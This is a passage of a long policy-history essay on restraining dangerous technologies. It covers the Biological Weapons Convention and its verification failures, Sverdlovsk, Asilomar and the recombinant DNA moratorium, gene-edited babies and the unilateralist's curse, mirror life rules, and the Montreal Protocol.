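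On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons. Officials then disagreed about whether toxins, the poisons that organisms produce, counted as chemical or biological weapons. Nixon renounced toxins too in February 1970, a decision that Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits to Meselson.

The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the United States decided to destroy its stockpile whether or not other countries signed an agreement. This decision fits neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the assurance game, because the American government thought restraint was better whatever its rivals did. A few scientists had helped to stop a weapons programme without any verification. However, the government did not value these weapons much, so the scientists' success is weak evidence about technologies that governments badly want.

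### A rule about purposes

The convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no protective or peaceful justification. It also bans equipment for delivering them as weapons. It does not list forbidden organisms, so it covers even those that nobody has made yet. But it also sets no maximum quantity, and members have no clear common standard for judging compliance, because the legality of a tank of anthrax bacteria depends on whether its owner is making vaccine or bombs. The American consultants of 1946 had tried to avoid judging motives by proposing to take dangerous atomic plants out of national control.

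Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together until 1971, when it agreed to separate them but insisted on a text without the verification provisions. Britain and the United States accepted this to get its signature. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) explains that they could do so partly because some powerful countries thought biological weapons less effective than others they had, so monitoring mattered less to them.

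A member that suspects a breach can consult the others or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union kept the veto that Baruch had tried to remove. Any verification depended on what Ward (2004) calls self-policing by the member states. Members later agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but these are politically but not legally binding. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (UNIDIR, 2023) describes verification as an "elusive" layer that the convention still lacks.

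### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme after signing the ban. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian maker of medicines but worked alongside the military's laboratories. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who moved to the United States in 1992, said that Biopreparat had employed more than 30,000 people at its peak and the whole programme about twice as many. By his account, one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year in wartime. He also recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation and had assumed that the Americans had a secret programme. The American halt was real, but it did not reassure Soviet officials because they had no way of checking it.

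In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. Outsiders could not settle the matter for more than a decade, and Meselson himself found the meat explanation plausible after talking to Soviet doctors in the 1980s.

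After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The security police had removed the hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes showing that victims had inhaled the spores. The team also interviewed families to learn where each victim had lived and worked. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reported that most victims had been in a narrow zone running south from the military laboratory. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in several villages. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill. Bad meat would not have produced cases along the path of the wind.

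Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, had already revealed much of the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak, said that the military had caused it. His government acknowledged that the offensive programme had continued for years in breach of the convention. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits petered out in the mid-1990s without Western officials getting into the main Russian military laboratories.

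Tucker argues in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* that the convention failed to prevent such violations because it lacked formal measures to ensure compliance. The Soviet case is strong evidence that a shared rule does not restrain a government that wants the weapon and expects to escape detection, but weaker evidence that inspectors would have stopped the programme. This is because Biopreparat was designed to pass for a civilian organisation, and the programme continued even when the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk.

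### When no level of inspection works

Inspections can also fail because of what they reveal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, one state could arm secretly and another wants to make sure it does not. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but what they see may also help the inspecting state attack or build up its forces more effectively. If that state learns too much, it will gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it, and the inspected state will refuse to let the inspectors in.

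A simplified version can use the earlier payoffs, with 3 for each side if both keep the agreement, 4 for cheating unseen and 2 for cheating and being caught. As before, inspections deter cheating if *q*, the probability that they catch it, is at least one half. If the inspecting state breaks the agreement, it gets 1, as in an ordinary race, plus any advantage gained from the inspections. Suppose this advantage is *sq*, where *s* measures how many unrelated secrets are exposed while detecting violations. The inspecting state keeps the agreement as long as 1 + *sq* is no more than 3, so *q* can be at most 2/*s*.

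| Payoff from cheating unseen | Secrets exposed (*s*) | Lowest *q* that deters cheating | Highest *q* that is safe for the inspected state | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 50% | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 50% | 40% | None |
| 12 | 2.5 | 90% | 80% | None |
| 12 | 0 | 90% | 100% | Yes |

In the second row, inspections that catch cheats 40 percent of the time are too weak to deter them, but inspections that catch them half the time already reveal too much. The talks can therefore fail even if neither side wants a war or intends to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections expose nothing else of military value, as in the last row, an agreement is possible however tempting cheating is, because the two sides can always agree on inspections strict enough to deter it.

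States can avoid the problem when spies or satellites detect enough to verify compliance without the other side's help. Coe and Vaynman argue that the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s were possible because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, whom Britain refused partly because they would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

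After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The sites they wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him. At the time, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

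Negotiators can also change the trade-off by lowering *s* in the table, as they did for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty limited access. At one Soviet factory, the Americans used a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

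Coe and Vaynman do not test their theory on biological weapons, but it suggests that these are a hard case. They expect intrusive inspections to be necessary when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, and biological weapons can be all three. Inspectors would also have to enter drug companies with trade secrets and military laboratories that study defences against germs. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a related difficulty, which is that states want to curb military competition without restricting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. However, the Soviet refusal of inspections in 1971 is poor evidence for the theory, because a government planning a secret weapons programme would have refused them even if they had threatened none of its other secrets.

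### The collapse of 2001 and the talks in 2026

Members of the convention tried to add inspection in the 1990s. Revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and the adoption of a chemical weapons treaty with inspectors had increased support for it. In 1994 they set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding instrument, including "possible verification measures". By spring 2001 its chairman had produced a full text. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits to some of them, and allowed an international body to investigate suspected violations.

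The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and said that amendments could not save it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". In terms of the model, the inspections would have revealed too much even though they were too weak to deter cheats. American drug companies had also lobbied against routine visits. Six weeks after the rejection, The New York Times reported that American agencies had been running secret defensive projects, one of which had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Whether or not these projects influenced the decision, a government would not want foreign inspectors to see such work, and inspectors might have struggled to classify it as defensive.

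Supporters of the protocol replied that it was meant to make cheating harder and more expensive, and did not need to catch every violator. Other governments had their own objections to the text, especially over export controls, so American consent might not have been enough. Ward traces the failure to a "badly flawed" mandate in 1994. At a review conference in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the meeting broke up without agreement.

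Verification did not return to the formal agenda until 2022, when the members created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, so any one state can block its decisions. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends that another working group develop verification measures and report to the review conference after next. It does not propose an inspectorate. Under the draft, investigations should balance effective verification against the protection of national security information and commercial secrets, which leaves the dispute of 2001 for the next group to resolve.

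Even this has been hard to agree on. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has followed these meetings for two decades, reports that Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions and that the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. When the session ended in August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, some of it only informally, and had five working days left. These partial agreements lapse if the whole report fails. Some of the hardest disputes were about other issues. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls, where some states want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep the right to refuse exports.

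CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes an Italian ambassador warning that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates the convention still had no way to verify compliance. The next review conference is due in 2027.

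### Why chemical weapons have inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is evidence that states will sometimes open civilian industry to inspection. Chemical companies have trade secrets too, and many of their products have both peaceful and military uses. The treaty nevertheless created an international inspectorate in The Hague, which by 2023 had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. Some biotechnology and pharmaceutical plants already come under the treaty's rules.

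The negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty made inspection less threatening in several ways. Like the biological treaty, it defines the weapons by their purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals and threshold quantities that determine which plants inspectors visit and what they look for. In the 1980s governments ran many trial inspections at chemical and military sites and revised the procedures based on what they learned. The treaty also lets a state cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the inspection. These measures are consistent with Coe and Vaynman's theory that an agreement becomes possible once inspectors can detect violations without learning much else.

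Trager has a simpler explanation, that governments wanted monitoring for chemical weapons because they thought them more effective on the battlefield than biological ones. The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns how much states wanted inspection and the other how much it would harm them. But both are difficult to measure before a negotiation ends, and calling the trade-off mild whenever a treaty succeeds explains very little. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by using officials' assessments from the time.

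Members of the chemical treaty have not tested its most intrusive form of inspection either. A member can demand a short-notice visit to almost any site in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspectors also cannot enforce the treaty. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but international investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons.

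Dando and Whitby (2025) still regard the chemical treaty as the model and argue that an effective biological convention will probably need similar declarations, visits and inspections. But copying the chemical treaty would not be simple. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material, whereas a laboratory can grow a new supply of bacteria from a small sample, so destroying biological stocks gives less protection. An agreed list of organisms would miss newly engineered ones.

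### What the stigma is worth

Defenders of the convention say it has restrained states by making biological weapons disreputable. Trager argues that such treaties matter even when states violate them. He points out that Syria is the only country to have recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. Guthrie thinks the convention played a major part in preventing the spread that many commentators had feared.

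The Soviet programme offers some support for this. The government spent heavily to disguise it and denied the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak for 13 years, which suggests that exposure would have been damaging. A secret arsenal is also less useful, since a state cannot openly threaten anyone with it. But the stigma did not stop the Soviet Union from building the weapons, and the secrecy it encouraged made the violation harder to discover.

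The broader evidence is hard to interpret because governments had other reasons to avoid biological weapons. NTI dates the end of the Canadian, French and British programmes to the 1950s, and the American one ended in 1969, so none of them stopped because of the convention. Trager acknowledges that nobody can be very certain what states would have built or used without the convention, but thinks they would likely have used these weapons more, because some leaders are willing to shock and intimidate. Chemical weapons also carry a stigma, and their treaty has inspectors, yet Syria used them repeatedly after joining it, while no government is known to have used biological weapons in war since 1975. The limited military value of biological weapons, which Meselson had pointed out to Kissinger, may explain more of that record than either stigma or inspection.

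## Biologists who agreed to hold back: recombinant DNA, gene-edited babies and mirror life

A small group of molecular biologists came closer than most expert groups to halting a danger by asking their colleagues to stop. They paused some of their own experiments while governments were still ratifying the Biological Weapons Convention, and they had no treaty, law or inspectors to enforce their request.

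Their concern was recombinant DNA, which biologists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to copy it inside the bacterium *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a harmful combination might spread from a laboratory worker to other people.

### The pause of 1974

Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the alarm to an experiment planned by Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University. Mertz wanted to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*. Other biologists objected, and Berg postponed the work. The dispute led to a small meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. That summer, scientists at another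 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks of joining DNA, and the academy asked Berg for help.

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter also urged caution with other animal DNA, and asked for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and an international meeting early the next year. The signatories admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile work.

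Many scientists protested the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no breach became known, though in such a small field rivals would probably have heard of one.

Time's *Doomsday* compares the moratorium with the physicists' attempt to withhold their fission results in 1939. Four of the eleven people who signed Berg's letter had done the experiments it cited, whereas Szilard and Weisskopf had been outsiders. Szilard's circle had relied on private letters and cables, but Berg's committee published its request in *Science* and *Nature*, where all the competitors could see that the others had read it. The biologists also asked for a delay of months, with a meeting at the end.

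A single defector would also have done less damage than Joliot did. If one laboratory had ignored Berg, the others would have fallen somewhat behind it, but their restraint would still have kept most of its value because it would have reduced the number of risky experiments.

### Containment levels and grant money

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. The scientists agreed to replace the pause with precautions suited to each kind of experiment. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers sorted experiments by estimated risk, from minimal to high, and advised against a few that seemed too dangerous for any containment then available.

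The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with two scales of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where people worked carefully, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks. Biological containment ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a weakened strain that tests, including tests on animals, had shown did not survive outside the laboratory. Experiments that copied random pieces of DNA from most mammals required P3 and EK2. The same experiments with primate DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because primate viruses are more likely to infect people.

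With the containment levels, scientists who disagreed about the danger of an experiment could still look up what kind of lab and which bacterium it required, and a safety committee could check both. Almost nobody had data on the hazards, so the levels were based on informed guesses, but they worked because everyone could apply them in the same way.

The NIH enforced its guidelines through its grants. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) explain in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that every institution with NIH funding had to comply. Universities therefore had a reason to police their own staff, since one careless group could put other people's grants at risk. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated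 the work with a certified carrier. Private companies did not depend on NIH grants but followed the guidelines voluntarily. They had a reason to appear responsible because Congress was considering legislation.

Other countries needed their own rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as key to issuing guidelines on both sides of the ocean. Its members and Berg's group formed what Haas called an epistemic community.

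Berg's moratorium is a counterexample to the claim that restraint needs verification and enforcement, but it lasted only seven months, and the biologists used that time to begin building both. It is much easier to get competitors to wait for a meeting than to wait indefinitely, and by the time they might have lost patience, the NIH was preparing to make compliance a condition of its grants.

### Precaution or false alarm?

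The biologists had some advantages that other elites lack. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and most of their leaders knew one another. They were also postponing work they expected to resume. None of them faced an enemy who might use the delay to build a weapon.

The organisers of Asilomar focused the agenda on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This made agreement possible in a few days, but guidelines enforced through American grants could not restrain Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme that was expanding at the same time.

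Critics also complained that scientists had decided on the public's behalf how much risk to accept. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The panel let the research go ahead with a few extra precautions. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules like these helped the biotechnology industry grow around Boston, which would mean that many biologists feared the public more than they needed to.

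The most serious objection is that the experts overestimated the danger. NIH scientists tested one of the feared scenarios on mice and found that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. Imperiale and Casadevall think the fears of "Frankenstein-type microbes" were greatly overstated. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, was already arguing at Asilomar that the pause should end.

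The clean record of the first few years proves little, because laboratories were taking precautions. But biologists have since done enormous numbers of these experiments under light containment without the epidemics some of them feared, so the risk of most of this work seems to have been very low.

But a reasonable precaution can turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose an experiment has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the disaster would do a thousand times as much harm as a short delay. The delay prevents ten times as much expected harm as it causes, yet in 99 cases out of 100 it will look like a false alarm afterwards. By this standard, Berg's committee made a defensible decision, because the pause was short and the signatories asked for research that could prove them wrong.

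The same arithmetic can be abused to justify stopping almost anything, however weak the evidence, if the imagined disaster is large enough. *Mirror Life*, an essay sceptical of the warning discussed below, argues that biologists have repeatedly raised alarms about research that then brought benefits without the predicted disasters, and that the fear kept shaping policy after the panic had passed. An elite's warning therefore deserves more weight if its members say what evidence would change their minds and if the resulting rules are easy to loosen. The NIH guidelines did well on both counts. But regulators can't safely loosen rules by trial and error if the first error might be irreversible.

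### He Jiankui and the unilateralist's curse

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of human embryos and that twin girls had been born from them (Distillations, *The CRISPR Babies*, 2025). He Jiankui had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to make the children resistant to HIV. This is called heritable or germline editing because changes made to an embryo can pass to later generations.

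Scientists had tried to prevent this in the way that worked in the 1970s. *Trust in Science*, a paper written before the announcement, notes that the CRISPR discussions followed a similar course: informal talks, then a published call for a ban on certain uses, then a larger conference. At that conference, in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

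The statement had no equivalent of P3 or EK2, and it did not specify how safe editing had to be or who would decide that society had agreed. In 2017 a report from the US National Academies said that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions, and He Jiankui cited it in support of his project. Chinese guidelines already forbade using edited embryos in pregnancies but had no clear penalties. Control over funding did not stop him either. Chinese investigators found that he had raised money independently and deliberately avoided oversight. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime.

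*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general problem that helps explain such cases. Suppose several people could each carry out a project that would affect everyone, and each will do so if they judge it good on balance. If the project is harmful, most of them will probably see this, but it will still go ahead if just one overestimates the benefits enough to think it worthwhile. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake.

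If each of *n* people independently goes ahead with probability *p*, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| People able to act | At least one acts, if each has a 5% chance | At least one acts, if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
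| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

If each person has an independent 5 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does so passes one half with 14 people. To keep the overall risk at 5 percent with 100 people, each would need a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Even a scientific consensus that persuades 95 percent of those able to act is therefore almost useless as a barrier.

This differs from both games described earlier, because everyone in the model wants what is best for all and they disagree only about what that is. Changing the payoffs so that cooperation is in each person's interest would not solve the problem when someone sincerely believes that the project is good for humanity. The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action. In a body that decides by consensus, like the working group on the Biological Weapons Convention, 100 states that each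 have a 5 percent chance of objecting will almost never agree.

People who understand the problem can correct for it by asking, before they act alone, why nobody else has acted and whether the others may have seen a flaw. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the usual result depends on people neglecting this step. In its main example, 15 people each form an impression of a project, and each impression has a 75 percent chance of being right. If they follow their impressions, the chance that at least one of them carries out a harmful project is almost 99 percent. If they reason correctly about one another, each acts on a favourable impression only about 15 percent of the time, which reduces the chance to about 43 percent. That is still not a safe level for an irreversible mistake. A majority vote would reduce the chance to less than 2 percent, provided that the losing side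 obeyed it.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks society often has the problem under control. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because later trials should catch its side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and rare but extreme disasters, which lack such checks.

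The model fits He Jiankui only partly. He also stood to gain fame and perhaps money, and people do not decide independently whether to edit embryos, since one person's prison sentence may deter others and a success may encourage them. But the table shows why a norm that held among a few laboratories in 1974 may fail once the tools are cheap and many clinics can use them.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

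In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. That August NPR (2025) interviewed Cathy Tie, whose new company was the first to announce that it would try to create gene-edited babies. "We want to be the company that does this in the light," Tie said.

Two other start-ups, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, were reported in 2025 to have similar ambitions. According to Undark (2026), Tie's company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 because of a conflict between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. The new company says that it will work only in the United States and that an independent review board will oversee its research. Stein (2026) reported in September that the company was testing its technology on cells.

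American rules prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015, Congress has imposed this ban mainly through a budget provision that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such trials. The barrier works while companies need federal permission. State "Right to Try" laws give some patients access to unapproved treatments, and *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a critical account from the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that Tie points to these laws as a way around the barrier.

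Tie told The Guardian that "there is no way to stop this", which became the headline of Kleeman (2026). The table partly supports this claim, at least over a long enough period, but anyone who wants to go first has an interest in calling the outcome inevitable. The start-ups still need doctors, clinics and investors, all of whom can lose a licence or face prosecution. A government that controls them can reduce both the number of groups able to go ahead and the chance that each one does.

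### Mirror life and the first binding rules

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life uses only one form of its main building blocks. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. According to BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, experts estimate that making one would take another 10 to 30 years.

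In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that the natural predators of bacteria might not recognise them. If so, mirror bacteria could spread with little to stop them. Several of the scientists who now oppose creating mirror bacteria had hoped to do so themselves, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. Leading researchers in China, the United States and Europe share their opposition. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

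In some ways, mirror life is an easier case than recombinant DNA. Mirror molecules may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but researchers can study them without making a mirror organism. Sebastian Oehm, who works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous". If most scientists share that view, they give up little by holding back, much as Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons.

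It is harder to decide how close to a living mirror cell researchers should be allowed to come. Some want to build a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in every cell, because it could help manufacture drugs. Others would forbid it because they think it is too large a step towards a living cell. Oehm argues for drawing the line well short of a living mirror cell, so that a small breach would not be a catastrophe. At a 2026 panel in Geneva described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher preferred narrow, clear red lines to sweeping frameworks. A narrow line is easier to agree on and check, but it leaves a smaller margin for error.

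David Perrin, a biochemist quoted by BBC Science Focus, disputes the warning. He points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and argues that several common antibiotics should still work. Researchers can test some of his claims without building a mirror organism, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such experiments. Even if Perrin is probably right, restraint sacrifices little as long as the rules don't restrict useful mirror molecules.

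Scientists and officials have held many meetings since the warning. At a conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, participants signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that major scientific organisations had not adopted one immediately, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for international guardrails well before anyone can create mirror life. Some experts have proposed a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention, but by December 2026 governments had not agreed on any binding international rule specific to mirror life.

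The United States has gone furthest. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal money for research it classes as dangerous, including the creation of mirror organisms. Work that could lead to such a result needs approval from an independent review body. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funds for up to five years.

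The government is using grants to enforce its rules, as the NIH did in 1976. Researchers must declare whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. With the payoffs used earlier, 4 for cheating and 3 for restraint, a 25 percent chance of detection deters cheating only if the penalty is at least 4. Five years without federal money would probably exceed that for a university laboratory, but it would mean little to a company with private investors. The policy states that stopping all such work would require new legislation. Universities must report privately funded projects but are only "strongly encouraged" to prevent them. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the country has no overarching law on laboratory safety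 with enforceable penalties. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

The unilateralist's curse gets worse over time. Suppose 50 laboratories eventually become able to create mirror life, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in any year. Over 30 years, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a norm that nearly everyone respects may not be enough when a single violation could have permanent effects.

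In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect that some scientists may try to create mirror life despite the warnings, because they reject the evidence, trust their own containment or imagine a weapon they could control. They recommend that the United States work with China first, share risk assessments openly and develop monitoring and verification. They also recommend that the United States commit to never making mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. An American government that accepts the scientists' warning has no reason to race, since a mirror organism would endanger Americans whoever made it. But it would still need to persuade other governments that it has no reason to race, and Soviet officials did not believe Nixon when he renounced biological weapons.

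## The Montreal Protocol: a warning that led to a binding treaty

In June 1974, a month before Berg's committee published its letter on recombinant DNA, the California chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs were already in household refrigerators and spray cans. Berg's group could start by postponing its own experiments, but Molina and Rowland had no control over the companies that made CFCs. Governments took 13 years to agree on binding limits. The treaty they signed, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, is the best example of an elite's warning leading to a shared measure, verification and enforcement.

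CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe to use in homes but also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. They drift up to the stratosphere over many years, and ultraviolet light there breaks off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to another oxygen atom and is then free to attack more ozone, so it can destroy many thousands of molecules. With less ozone overhead, people get more skin cancer and cataracts, wherever the CFCs were released.

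### From spray cans to a treaty

The first cuts in CFC use came without a treaty. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The American cuts mattered because the United States accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s. But refrigeration, foam and electronics companies kept using more, and by the mid-1980s world production was approaching its earlier peak.

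DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory unproven. It promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard, which left open what would count as reputable. Estimates of ozone loss also fell for a while. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered that estimate to 2 to 4 percent. By then, producers had largely stopped looking for substitutes because the alternatives cost more and new regulation seemed unlikely.

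Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs, because they could not agree on what to limit. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans. The European Community wanted to cap production capacity, and its companies had plenty to spare. Each side proposed what it had already done at home, so neither plan would have cost its sponsors much.

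Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this ozone hole. The hole alarmed the public, but scientists had not established its cause when governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. Aircraft measurements that implicated chlorine came out two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later said that the hole had played no part in the talks, though delegates are unlikely to have ignored it entirely.

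American companies had meanwhile changed their position. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which then had to decide whether to regulate CFCs further. Producers who expected new rules at home preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors, and in 1986 their trade association endorsed international limits.

### The working parts

The protocol first covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, with a separate limit for each group. Some of these chemicals destroy far more ozone than others, so the negotiators weighted each by its ozone-depleting potential, which is how much ozone a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-113, a solvent, has a value of 0.8, and one of the halons has a value of 10. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 therefore had a weighted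 total of 1,000 + 0.8 × 500 = 1,400. To halve this, it could use 700 tonnes of CFC-11 alone, 875 tonnes of CFC-113 alone, or any mixture of the two with a weighted total of 700.

With this unit, governments no longer had to agree whether spray cans were more wasteful than air conditioners. Unlike members of the Biological Weapons Convention, they also rarely had to judge anyone's purpose, because a tonne of CFC-11 counts the same whatever its intended use, apart from a few exemptions.

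The original timetable froze CFC use at 1986 levels from mid-1989, cut it by a fifth from 1993 and halved it from 1998. Developing countries that used little could delay each step by ten years. The limits applied to both production and consumption, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. The protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify early without the risk of being bound alone, and ratifications were public, so it could see who else had joined.

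Members had to stop buying the listed chemicals from non-members and, later, stop selling to them. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, and decided this was impractical because customs officers would have had nothing to detect.

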